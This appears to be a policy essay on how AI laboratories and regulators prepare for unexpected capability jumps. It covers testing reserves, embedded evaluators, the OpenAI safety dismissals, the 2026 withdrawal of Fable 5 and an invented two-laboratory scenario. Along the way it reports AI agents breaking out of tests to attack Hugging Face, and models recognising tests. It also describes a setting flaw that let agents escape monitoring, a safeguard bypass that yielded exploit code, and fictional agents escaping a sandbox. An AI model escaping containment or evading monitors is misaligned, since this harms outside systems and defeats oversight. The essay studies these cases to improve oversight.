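Earlier delays often use up the time a release schedule reserves for testing. Suppose a laboratory plans to finish a model on 1 March, test it for six weeks and launch in mid-April. If training runs four weeks late and the launch date doesn't move, testers have two weeks left. The laboratory could avoid this by launching six weeks after testers receive the model rather than on a fixed date.

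Safeguards held in reserve can become outdated. A filter tuned on one model may miss attacks that work on the next. Staff could run the filter silently on current models and record what it would have blocked. This would keep the filter up to date and show how many harmless requests it would stop.

Evaluators also need cash on hand. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one outside tester said his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws to test responsibly whether models can exploit them. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the team would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company dismissed the problem, telling him that its model could use the open internet to find new flaws. The article appeared three days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

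Several laboratories could share a reserve by relying on the same outside evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues that outside evaluators can concentrate this scarce expertise and share it among several companies, but only if outside assessment becomes normal practice.

Suppose each of five laboratories needs an emergency team in 1 month out of 10, independently of the others. Two shared teams would be enough in all but about 1 month in 117, so the industry could avoid paying for five teams that were idle 90% of the time. But a new training method might spread quickly and surprise every laboratory at once. If that happened in 1 month out of 50, the two teams would fall short about 1 month in 35, and three laboratories would get no help in the months when all five needed it.

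### How competition uses up reserves

A laboratory that holds people and computers back from product work gives its rivals an advantage, at least until something goes wrong. Jackson (2026), writing for the research organization RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience can also be a competitive advantage. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought accidents were inevitable in complex systems with closely dependent parts and little slack for catching errors. Jackson reasons that if AI accidents become routine, the winner will be whoever has the most benefit left after subtracting the harm from accidents, so a developer that started later but took more care could overtake the leader.

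Jackson writes mostly about countries and companies that use AI. His argument is weaker for the laboratories that build it, because other people bear much of the damage from an incident. Suppose a reserve costs $20 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 billion incident from 10% to 5%. It prevents $50 million of damage a year on average. If the laboratory would bear only 30% of the damage, it saves $15 million a year, which is less than the $20 million it spends on the reserve.

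A public commitment can help protect a reserve, but the wording matters. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, over four years, on research into controlling AI much smarter than people. Because this was a fixed amount, its share of the company's computing power would have fallen to about 2% within two years if the total had tripled every year. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the research in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received the promised computing power. A commitment would be more credible if it were a share of current computing power and the laboratory published how much its safety teams used.

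A laboratory could also guarantee that reserve engineers get their two weeks of practice even just before a launch, when managers are most tempted to cancel it. An outsider could check this from training records.

Laboratories have made release dates depend on test results, but the strongest such promise, Anthropic's commitment to pause, lasted only until February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since delayed models though no rule required it. A promise of a minimum testing period might last longer than a promise to pause, because the laboratory knows in advance how much time it must set aside.

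### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that models can be dangerous when used internally, that they can recognize tests, and that many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as how staff respond to a worrying result. Apollo Research therefore wants embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with the same access as employees.

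The best evidence for this comes from a pilot in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes one of the flaws METR found, in which changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that it was much less likely to be monitored. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

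Embedding can also speed up the response to an incident, because the evaluators already know the systems and the lawyers have already agreed on access. METR and Redwood Research lacked this advantage when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or see the relevant infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

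In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms for the others.

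| Organization | What it examines | Access | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently |
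| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its researchers analyze models' internal workings | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

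This is more access than outsiders usually get, but less than Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not meet the September pledge.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programs, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited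 Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers also think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

For capability surprises, Transluce's publication limit may matter most, because new abilities appear first in internal models, which it can't write about publicly. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a warning could still reach people with authority over the company. Transluce would not warn other laboratories, which might be months from the same surprise.

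### Secrecy and independence

Companies have secrets to protect, and a visiting evaluator may overhear some that are unrelated to safety. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed computers, separate rooms, and a cooling-off period before an evaluator can take a job with a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised. With strict enough rules, an embedded evaluator might be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join one directly. But rules that also kept evaluators from working inside a rival laboratory would split up the shared reserve that makes outside evaluators so useful.

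More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). To keep evaluators independent, its conditions would bar companies from owning their evaluators, doing other significant business with them, or making payment depend on the findings. The letter also calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

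OpenAI's program partly fits these conditions. Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI will cover its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends. Transluce also hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, and the two have not yet agreed on terms, so Transluce has a reason to maintain a good relationship with OpenAI. Goodfire's position is more awkward. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like contracting.

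Embedding also takes evaluators' time. Apollo Research's pilot will take 24 person-months, and Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators may have to pull staff away from other research and pre-release testing. A team permanently busy inside one company cannot serve as a reserve for other companies unless its contract lets it leave in an emergency.

### The OpenAI dismissals

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that internal teams know their systems far better than any visitor. Embedded evaluators therefore need employees who feel free to talk to them. Just before OpenAI's program began, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

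OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but did not explain what the three had done. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

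Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny being the source of a leak to the press and say they followed the working norms of the time. They argue that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

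Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company must be able to fire someone who mishandles secrets, and OpenAI may have had good reasons that it couldn't publish. But other employees don't know what the three did either, so cautious ones might now avoid METR altogether. That would slow the response to the next unexpected jump in capability, even if the dismissals were justified.

Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face announced the July break-in itself. It is more accurate for incidents that harm nobody outside the laboratory.

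OpenAI's list of approved employees limits what evaluators can hear, but employees on the list at least know that they may talk. A better rule would specify the few subjects that staff must not discuss with embedded evaluators, such as customers' data, and protect anyone who discussed other subjects in good faith.

### Testing the response beforehand

One way to rehearse a surprise is a tabletop exercise, in which the people in charge talk through an incident as if it were happening. A laboratory could give its on-call staff the facts of OpenAI's June 2026 alert in the order they arrived and ask whom they would phone. The exercise takes an afternoon and may reveal that two managers each expect the other to decide.

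A stress test increases the load until something fails. For example, a laboratory could add 10, then 20, then 50 false alerts a day and record when staff start taking more than half an hour to get to real ones. It could also run a stress test on paper by adding two unplanned models to next year's testing schedule.

An unannounced drill measures what people do when they haven't prepared. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends feeding synthetic attacks into a company's monitoring system and reporting how many reach a human reviewer, how many the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. If the software passed on 80% of the attacks and reviewers escalated half of those, only 40% would reach someone who could act, but a test of the software alone would show 80%. GovAI warns that the figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

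Frequent drills can lead staff to assume that a strange alert is another drill, much as OpenAI's staff let the June activity continue because it came from a test. Staff should therefore treat every alert as real until the drill's organizer, who must be reachable at any hour, tells them otherwise.

Most drills repeat a familiar emergency, so they are a poor test of how well an organization would handle a new one. For a better test, a laboratory could secretly train an old model to do something the test plan doesn't cover, then give it to the evaluation team as routine work. The laboratory would record how many days passed before somebody noticed the ability, and how many more before the team had a rough test for it. It could also record what work the team dropped to make time, and whether managers had intended that work to be dropped first.

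Indicator frameworks measure preparedness without a drill. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for whole countries. It covers a country's vulnerability to AI risks, its capacity to cope just after a shock, and its adaptive capacity, meaning longer-term policies that reduce the danger. For cyberattacks, the indicators could include how quickly organizations install security patches and how many specialists are in training.

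Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia. They identified some gaps, such as medical stockpiles, but couldn't say whether the country was resilient enough, because they had no standard to compare it with. Much of their data was also out of date or came from rankings, which show only whether a country is better prepared than others. They describe the framework as a preliminary input to planning. An evaluator that counted its trained reserve staff would have a similar problem, because the count would not show how many could start work at short notice.

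Experience outside AI gives reason for caution about such scores. The Australian trial drew partly on the Global Health Security Index, which in 2019 ranked the United States first for pandemic preparedness. The United States then had one of the higher COVID-19 death rates among rich countries. One country's result isn't enough to judge the index, and later research that adjusted for age and unreported deaths found that countries with higher scores generally did better, with the United States as an exception.

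OpenAI offers a rare chance to compare a rehearsal with a real event at an AI laboratory. In a July 2025 survey response, published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it said that within the past year it had successfully tested rapidly withdrawing a whole model, including from internal use. A year later, after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took nine days to find and shut down the last version of the research model involved. The rehearsal may have begun with a known model and a decision to withdraw it. If so, it left out the steps that took longest in 2026, which were working out what had happened and finding every copy.

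Even an accurate rehearsal helps only if someone acts on its findings. In 2016 British officials simulated a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one. They had not carried out all the recommendations when COVID-19 arrived. A laboratory could guard against this by repeating the failed part of a drill within a few weeks, with different people on duty, and telling its outside evaluators whether the result had improved.

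## What regulators can do when capability outruns their plans

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before releasing Claude Fable 5, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's safeguards against hacking. A public body can rarely do this. Legislators fix its budget a year or more ahead and often specify what the money is for. Civil service rules slow its hiring, and it has only the powers the law gives it. It also depends on companies for most of what it knows about their models.

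### Small agencies and large laboratories

In 2023 Britain gave the task force that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million. The next year, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American equivalent, now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom worked on the most advanced models. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the American center, recalls in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that its small team had neither the funding nor the access to work inside the laboratories. He thinks that gap remains.

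The three bodies have very different powers. The British institute has no legal right to test a model, and CAISI has also relied on voluntary agreements. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers to document what their general-purpose models can do and to reduce systemic risks, as an article in Just Security explains. From August 2026, the Commission can ask for information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulator with this range of powers can begin with a mild measure, if it has enough specialists to judge which one fits.

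The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argues that a requirement to test every frontier model before release would bind developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

Suppose five laboratories each finish a new model every two months, and each review takes one team 30 days. Reviewing all 30 models a year would require about two and a half teams. An agency with two teams could review 24, leaving six unreviewed. If a capability jump lengthened each review to 45 days, the same teams could review only 16 and would miss nearly half the models.

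The law would also have to specify what happens when a review is late. If developers may release a model after 30 days regardless, some models will go out unreviewed when the agency is overloaded. If developers must wait for the agency to finish, staff shortages will delay products, and companies will press politicians to waive the rule. As a compromise, the law could let developers release an unreviewed model only to vetted customers until the agency finishes its review.

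### A public database under load

Governments have already experienced an overload caused partly by AI. When someone reports a software flaw, an international program gives it an ID number. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database, which is part of the same standards agency as CAISI, then add a severity score and a list of affected products. Many organizations use these details to decide which flaws to fix first.

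Work on the database slowed sharply in February 2024, and thousands of flaws piled up without analysis. The agency hired a contractor and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September, but did not. By March 2025 its analysts were working at about their old speed, but the backlog was still growing because reports of new flaws had risen 32% in 2024. The numbering program was fragile too, and in April 2025 it came within about a day of losing its federal contract.

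The agency eventually stopped trying to analyze everything. In 2025 it set aside flaws published before 2018. In April 2026 it announced it would prioritize flaws that attackers were already exploiting and flaws in critical software or software the federal government uses. The rest would stay in the database without routine analysis.

The change came just in time. By mid-November, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic reported that month that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The database's analysts had analyzed a record of nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025. At that pace, they could analyze a little over a third of the flaws arriving in 2026.

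This is graceful degradation, but it began two years after the first collapse. The agency could have set the order of priority before 2024, because doing so didn't require knowing how AI would develop. The order seems sensible, since attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to VulnCheck. But analysts can't always tell in advance which flaws those will be, and a flaw that gets priority only once it is under attack gets it too late to help the first victims.

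Outside help also mattered. The US cybersecurity agency CISA began publishing its own analysis of some security flaws in 2024, and private companies sold theirs. An AI regulator may get less help from outside, because unreleased models, unlike most descriptions of security flaws, aren't public.

President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to find and check flaws and coordinate repairs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relied on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

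### How Washington withdrew two models

The White House had struggled for weeks to decide what kind of oversight it wanted. In early May, officials floated a system for vetting models before release, modeled on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, but backed away from it within 48 hours (Bailey, 2026, *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*). According to an essay in Just Security, Trump pulled a draft order later that month, hours before he was due to sign it, because he worried it might slow American companies in their race with China.

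He signed a revised order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order also directed agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability to determine which models the framework covered. It explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

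Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, when neither the framework nor the test existed. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. On 10 June, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

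Meanwhile, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time.

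The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that it probably rested on a 2018 law that lets Commerce privately tell a company by letter that it needs a license. Commerce had regularly used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never on this scale.

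Over the next two weeks, Anthropic repeated the Amazon researchers' work with other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

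On 26 June, the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. According to a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, the Commerce Department "strong-armed Anthropic into changing its safety protocols".

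### A fast power that fitted badly

The order had two advantages. Officials could use it within days of learning about the problem, far faster than the Federal Reserve acted over Silicon Valley Bank, and they lifted it after 18 days. An early stop can also be reasonable when nobody yet knows how serious a weakness is, since finding one way past a filter suggests there may be others.

But export controls restrict who receives a technology, and this model was dangerous in the hands of any user who knew the trick. Taken literally, the order allowed an American criminal to use Fable 5 but barred a British engineer repairing a hospital's software. It stopped the criminal only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two apart and cut off both. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted the model withdrawn from everyone.

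A milder measure was technically possible because Fable 5 already sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government could have asked Anthropic to send every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 while testers examined the bypass, leaving Fable 5 available for other work. If the tests had found a more serious weakness, a full withdrawal would still have been possible.

Officials may have tried an intermediate measure, since one told Axios that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. But they had no agreed test for how dangerous the bypass was and no published rule for what should follow. *Redeploying Fable 5* also complains that governments have no shared standard for when to act on a weakness in a model's safeguards. The episode is therefore better evidence that no intermediate measure was ready than that the existing power was flexible.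 However, most of the evidence that the bypass was minor comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own evidence.

Officials then began to improvise intermediate measures. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners. Companies had seen what happened to Anthropic, so a request was hard to refuse. OpenAI received approval for a broad launch on 8 July, according to Axios reporting cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That analysis, by Adam Conner, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one.

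The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. An unpublished framework can still guide officials in a crisis, but developers can't prepare for conditions they haven't seen.

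### Powers that come in steps

Conner proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts, and perhaps a congressional override. With an expiry date, officials would have to explain why a restriction should continue. If the June order had lasted 14 days, Commerce would have had to renew it once, and by then could have considered Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. In a harder case, a very short limit would be risky because the restriction could lapse before testers finished. The law could allow renewals but require stronger evidence each time. The regulator could also publish what the developer must fix, as the AI Security Institute did when it paused its own tests.

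The size of the first step should depend on how serious the problem is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would score a bypass on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

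The technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right. A regulator could attach a default response to each level, from a deadline for repairs to immediate withdrawal. It shouldn't leave the scoring to the developer, because the developer would benefit from a low score. The scale covers only misuse, so it would not have helped with the agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests.

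A staged license would turn the informal handling of GPT-5.6 into a rule. A developer might first get permission to serve a hundred vetted customers, then the general public, and finally customers who want to run the model unattended for days. Each stage would produce evidence for deciding whether to allow the next, and the regulator could move a model back one stage without withdrawing it.

This works only while the developer controls the model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and run the model privately. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that even the developer then loses control. A regulator would have to do all its testing before publication, but *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the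 federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

Resident evaluators, who work for the government inside a laboratory, would address the dependence on company information. Taylor compares today's testing to checking a computer chip only at the end of the production line, where engineers learn that it failed but not which step caused the failure. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with only about five leading laboratories to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. Resident evaluators would still need a quick way to turn findings into decisions, which the Fed's supervisors lacked.

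Incident reporting is cheaper and gives a regulator some warning from laboratories where it has no staff. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

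What regulators learn from incident reports depends heavily on what counts as an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these state laws with a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. The draft doesn't require actual harm, so it would cover more near misses. But unlike the state laws, it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. A good definition would include both near misses and this kind of deception. OpenAI's agents had taken over a shared service two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and a report at that stage would have been far more useful than one about the damage.

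A broad definition also brings in more reports, and a small agency could develop a backlog like the one for vulnerabilities. The agency could first ask for a few standard facts, such as which model was involved and whether it could reach outside systems, and request full details only for the worst cases.

Governments can also use their power as customers. Taylor wants federal agencies to buy an AI system only if published tests show what it does reliably and where it fails. The government has done something similar for encryption products since 1995. Agencies could begin without a licensing law, though a developer that doesn't need federal contracts could ignore the requirement.

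Sharing tests between countries would make better use of scarce specialists. The American and British institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. If one led on biology and the other on hacking, each could build deeper tests, although a few overlapping tests would help catch mistakes. Secrecy is now the main obstacle. Conner notes that nobody outside the framework knows whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, and the June order's wording would have barred the British institute's foreign staff along with everyone else. An agreement made beforehand could exempt allied testers from such an order, since they may be best able to judge whether it is necessary.

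### The bills of December 2026

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
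|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval for each advanced model | Government safety standards; the commerce secretary can block a release |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Models used only internally | Not the bill's main focus | Not the bill's main focus | Testing before internal use too |
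| Pace of development | No direct limits | No direct limits | Regulator can limit growth in capability or in the resources that go into it |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address capability surprises, because it covers models before their release and could slow development if oversight fell behind. It would also make developers liable for harm their models do to outsiders through unintended actions. The commerce secretary could issue emergency stops almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. At the latest pace METR has measured, AI time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

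Until then, the government would be much as it was in June 2026, able to stop a model but with few milder measures prepared. Congress could reduce the problem by introducing the simplest of these measures first. Incident reporting and a power to limit a model to vetted customers need far fewer staff than a full set of safety standards.

Other proposals would leave the regulator weaker. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already is. The requirement would also put the burden of proof back on whoever suspects danger, who has the least evidence when capability jumps unexpectedly.

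In the meantime, the White House is relying on voluntary commitments. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told laboratories in October to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December it agreed deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for technical controls should follow a month later.

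These dates give the companies concrete steps to take long before any of the bills could take effect, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Six companies will also compete for scarce auditors in the same few weeks. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that such promises cover only what the companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

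### Abuse of discretion

Flexible powers also let a regulator favor its friends. Conner describes how an administration could secretly name one political party's committee a "trusted partner", giving it early access to a powerful model before an election, while refusing the other party. It could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. The June order invited suspicion of this kind of bias because the government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. Without knowing the order's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether officials were worried about hacking, punishing a critic, or both.

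Publishing the criteria and letting courts review each decision would make abuse harder, but would also slow decisions down. It would be reasonable to let officials impose short, narrow restrictions without a judge's approval, but require approval for anything longer or broader. Some evidence about hacking methods would have to stay secret, so the judge would need to review it in private.

American free-speech law may limit these powers further. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections anyway. When American officials license speech, courts generally expect them to decide promptly, allow quick judicial review, and justify each refusal. Deadlines and judicial review would improve almost any system of AI oversight. Requiring officials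 to justify refusals is harder to combine with safety cases, which put the burden of justification on the developer.

### Judging systems more capable than the overseer

The other main objection is that no set of powers helps a regulator that can't understand what it regulates. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six forms of AI oversight, from the use of risk scores in criminal sentencing to the voluntary commitments of leading laboratories. Forcing a company to disclose how its sentencing tool works would solve much of the problem, because any trained statistician could then assess the tool. Disclosure helps much less when a model can recognize a test and change its behavior.

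The FDA scores well on accountability in Rost's comparison. By early 2025 it had authorized more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, but none used generative AI, and most did one narrow job that FDA reviewers could still assess. A regulator that copied the FDA's procedures for frontier models would not automatically gain reviewers able to judge those models.

Rost also finds that the power to correct or halt a system, and an institution's resilience, hold up better than the public's ability to understand and contest decisions. The ratings are one person's judgments, and they can't show whether the weakest arrangements struggle because the AI is so capable or because companies made them voluntary. But the pattern makes sense, since stopping a system takes less understanding than following its reasoning.

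Taylor offers a partial answer to the objection. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that anyone could check by computer in minutes. An overseer can therefore sometimes verify work it could not have done itself. Regulators could ask developers for evidence that is easy to check, such as a formal proof that a piece of security software does what it should. Taylor admits that engineering, biotechnology and defense lag behind mathematics here, and nobody can yet write a proof that a model won't help build a weapon.

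Where a regulator can't check such evidence, it can rely more on limits that don't require it to understand the model. For example, an inspector can count the running copies of a model or confirm that a stop command works. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth could work similarly if the regulator applied them to computing power, which is much easier to measure than capability. The regulator would have to keep revising such a limit, because better algorithms would gradually weaken it by letting developers get more capability from the same computing power.

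## One capability jump under two designs, and how to combine them

A limit on computing power is a barrier that works only while the regulator is roughly right about what a given amount of computing can produce. Other barriers depend on forecasts too. A filter blocks the kinds of request its designers expected, and an isolated test environment contains agents about as capable as its builders expected. Reserves, authority to stop work and fallback modes are meant for use after a forecast has failed, but they compete with barriers for money and staff.

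### What each approach asks for

| | Barriers | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| What planners must know | Which hazards exist, how they could cause harm, and what would block them | Which functions to protect first, and what help would be useful in many different emergencies |
| What the organization prepares | Filters, isolation, computer security, tests and thresholds | Spare people and time, authority to stop, agreements with neighbors, fallback modes |
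| What an outsider can check | Whether a barrier is in place and how often it fails under attack | Whether the staff and agreements exist, and how past drills went |
| How it fails | Suddenly, when harm takes a path nobody planned for or one cause defeats several barriers | Gradually, as managers use up the reserve, or at once, when events outrun the staff |
| What it costs in quiet times | Upkeep, and harmless requests that the filters refuse | Continuing pay and upkeep for people and equipment that look idle |

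Outsiders can test barriers much more easily than reserves. An inspector can send a thousand harmful requests through a filter and count how many succeed, but can't create a real surprise to see whether the reserve staff cope. A regulator that rewards only what it can measure will therefore push laboratories towards barriers, even where a larger reserve would do more good.

The two approaches overlap, since a fallback mode also takes planning and a barrier can limit harm after an attack has begun. They differ mainly in how much planners must know about the danger in advance. A filter for attack code is useless against an unexpected ability in biology, but an engineer with the authority to take a model offline can do so in either case.

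### An invented jump at two laboratories

Alder and Birch are invented laboratories. Both plan to release a new model in week 10, and both expect their models to reach a threshold for hacking ability in about six months. Models that reach it need stronger safeguards, which take the usual team 12 weeks to build. The laboratories have identical barriers, including a test environment with a flaw that neither has noticed and that a capable agent could use to reach the internet.

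Birch has three things that Alder lacks. It can move 12 trained engineers from other work, which cuts the time to build the safeguards to 8 weeks. Its on-call engineer may restrict any model without asking an executive. It also has a fallback mode in which a model runs only on machines that share no services with the rest of the company.

| Week | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unfinished version of the model breaks into a practice network in 3 of 10 attempts. Staff save the result for the formal assessment in week 6 | After the same result, the on-call engineer puts the model into the fallback mode, and the reserve engineers start on the safeguards |
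| 2 | Staff across the company use the model to write code | Staff return to an older model and work more slowly |
| 3 | Agents find the flaw and enter another company's servers. The on-call engineer sees an alert but needs two days to get approval to stop them | Agents try the same route, but their machines have no connection to it |
| 5 | Alder has halted all work with the model and is investigating | Staff find the attempts in the logs and repair the flaw |
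| 6 | The formal assessment confirms that the model is over the threshold, and work on the safeguards begins | A harder test confirms the same thing |
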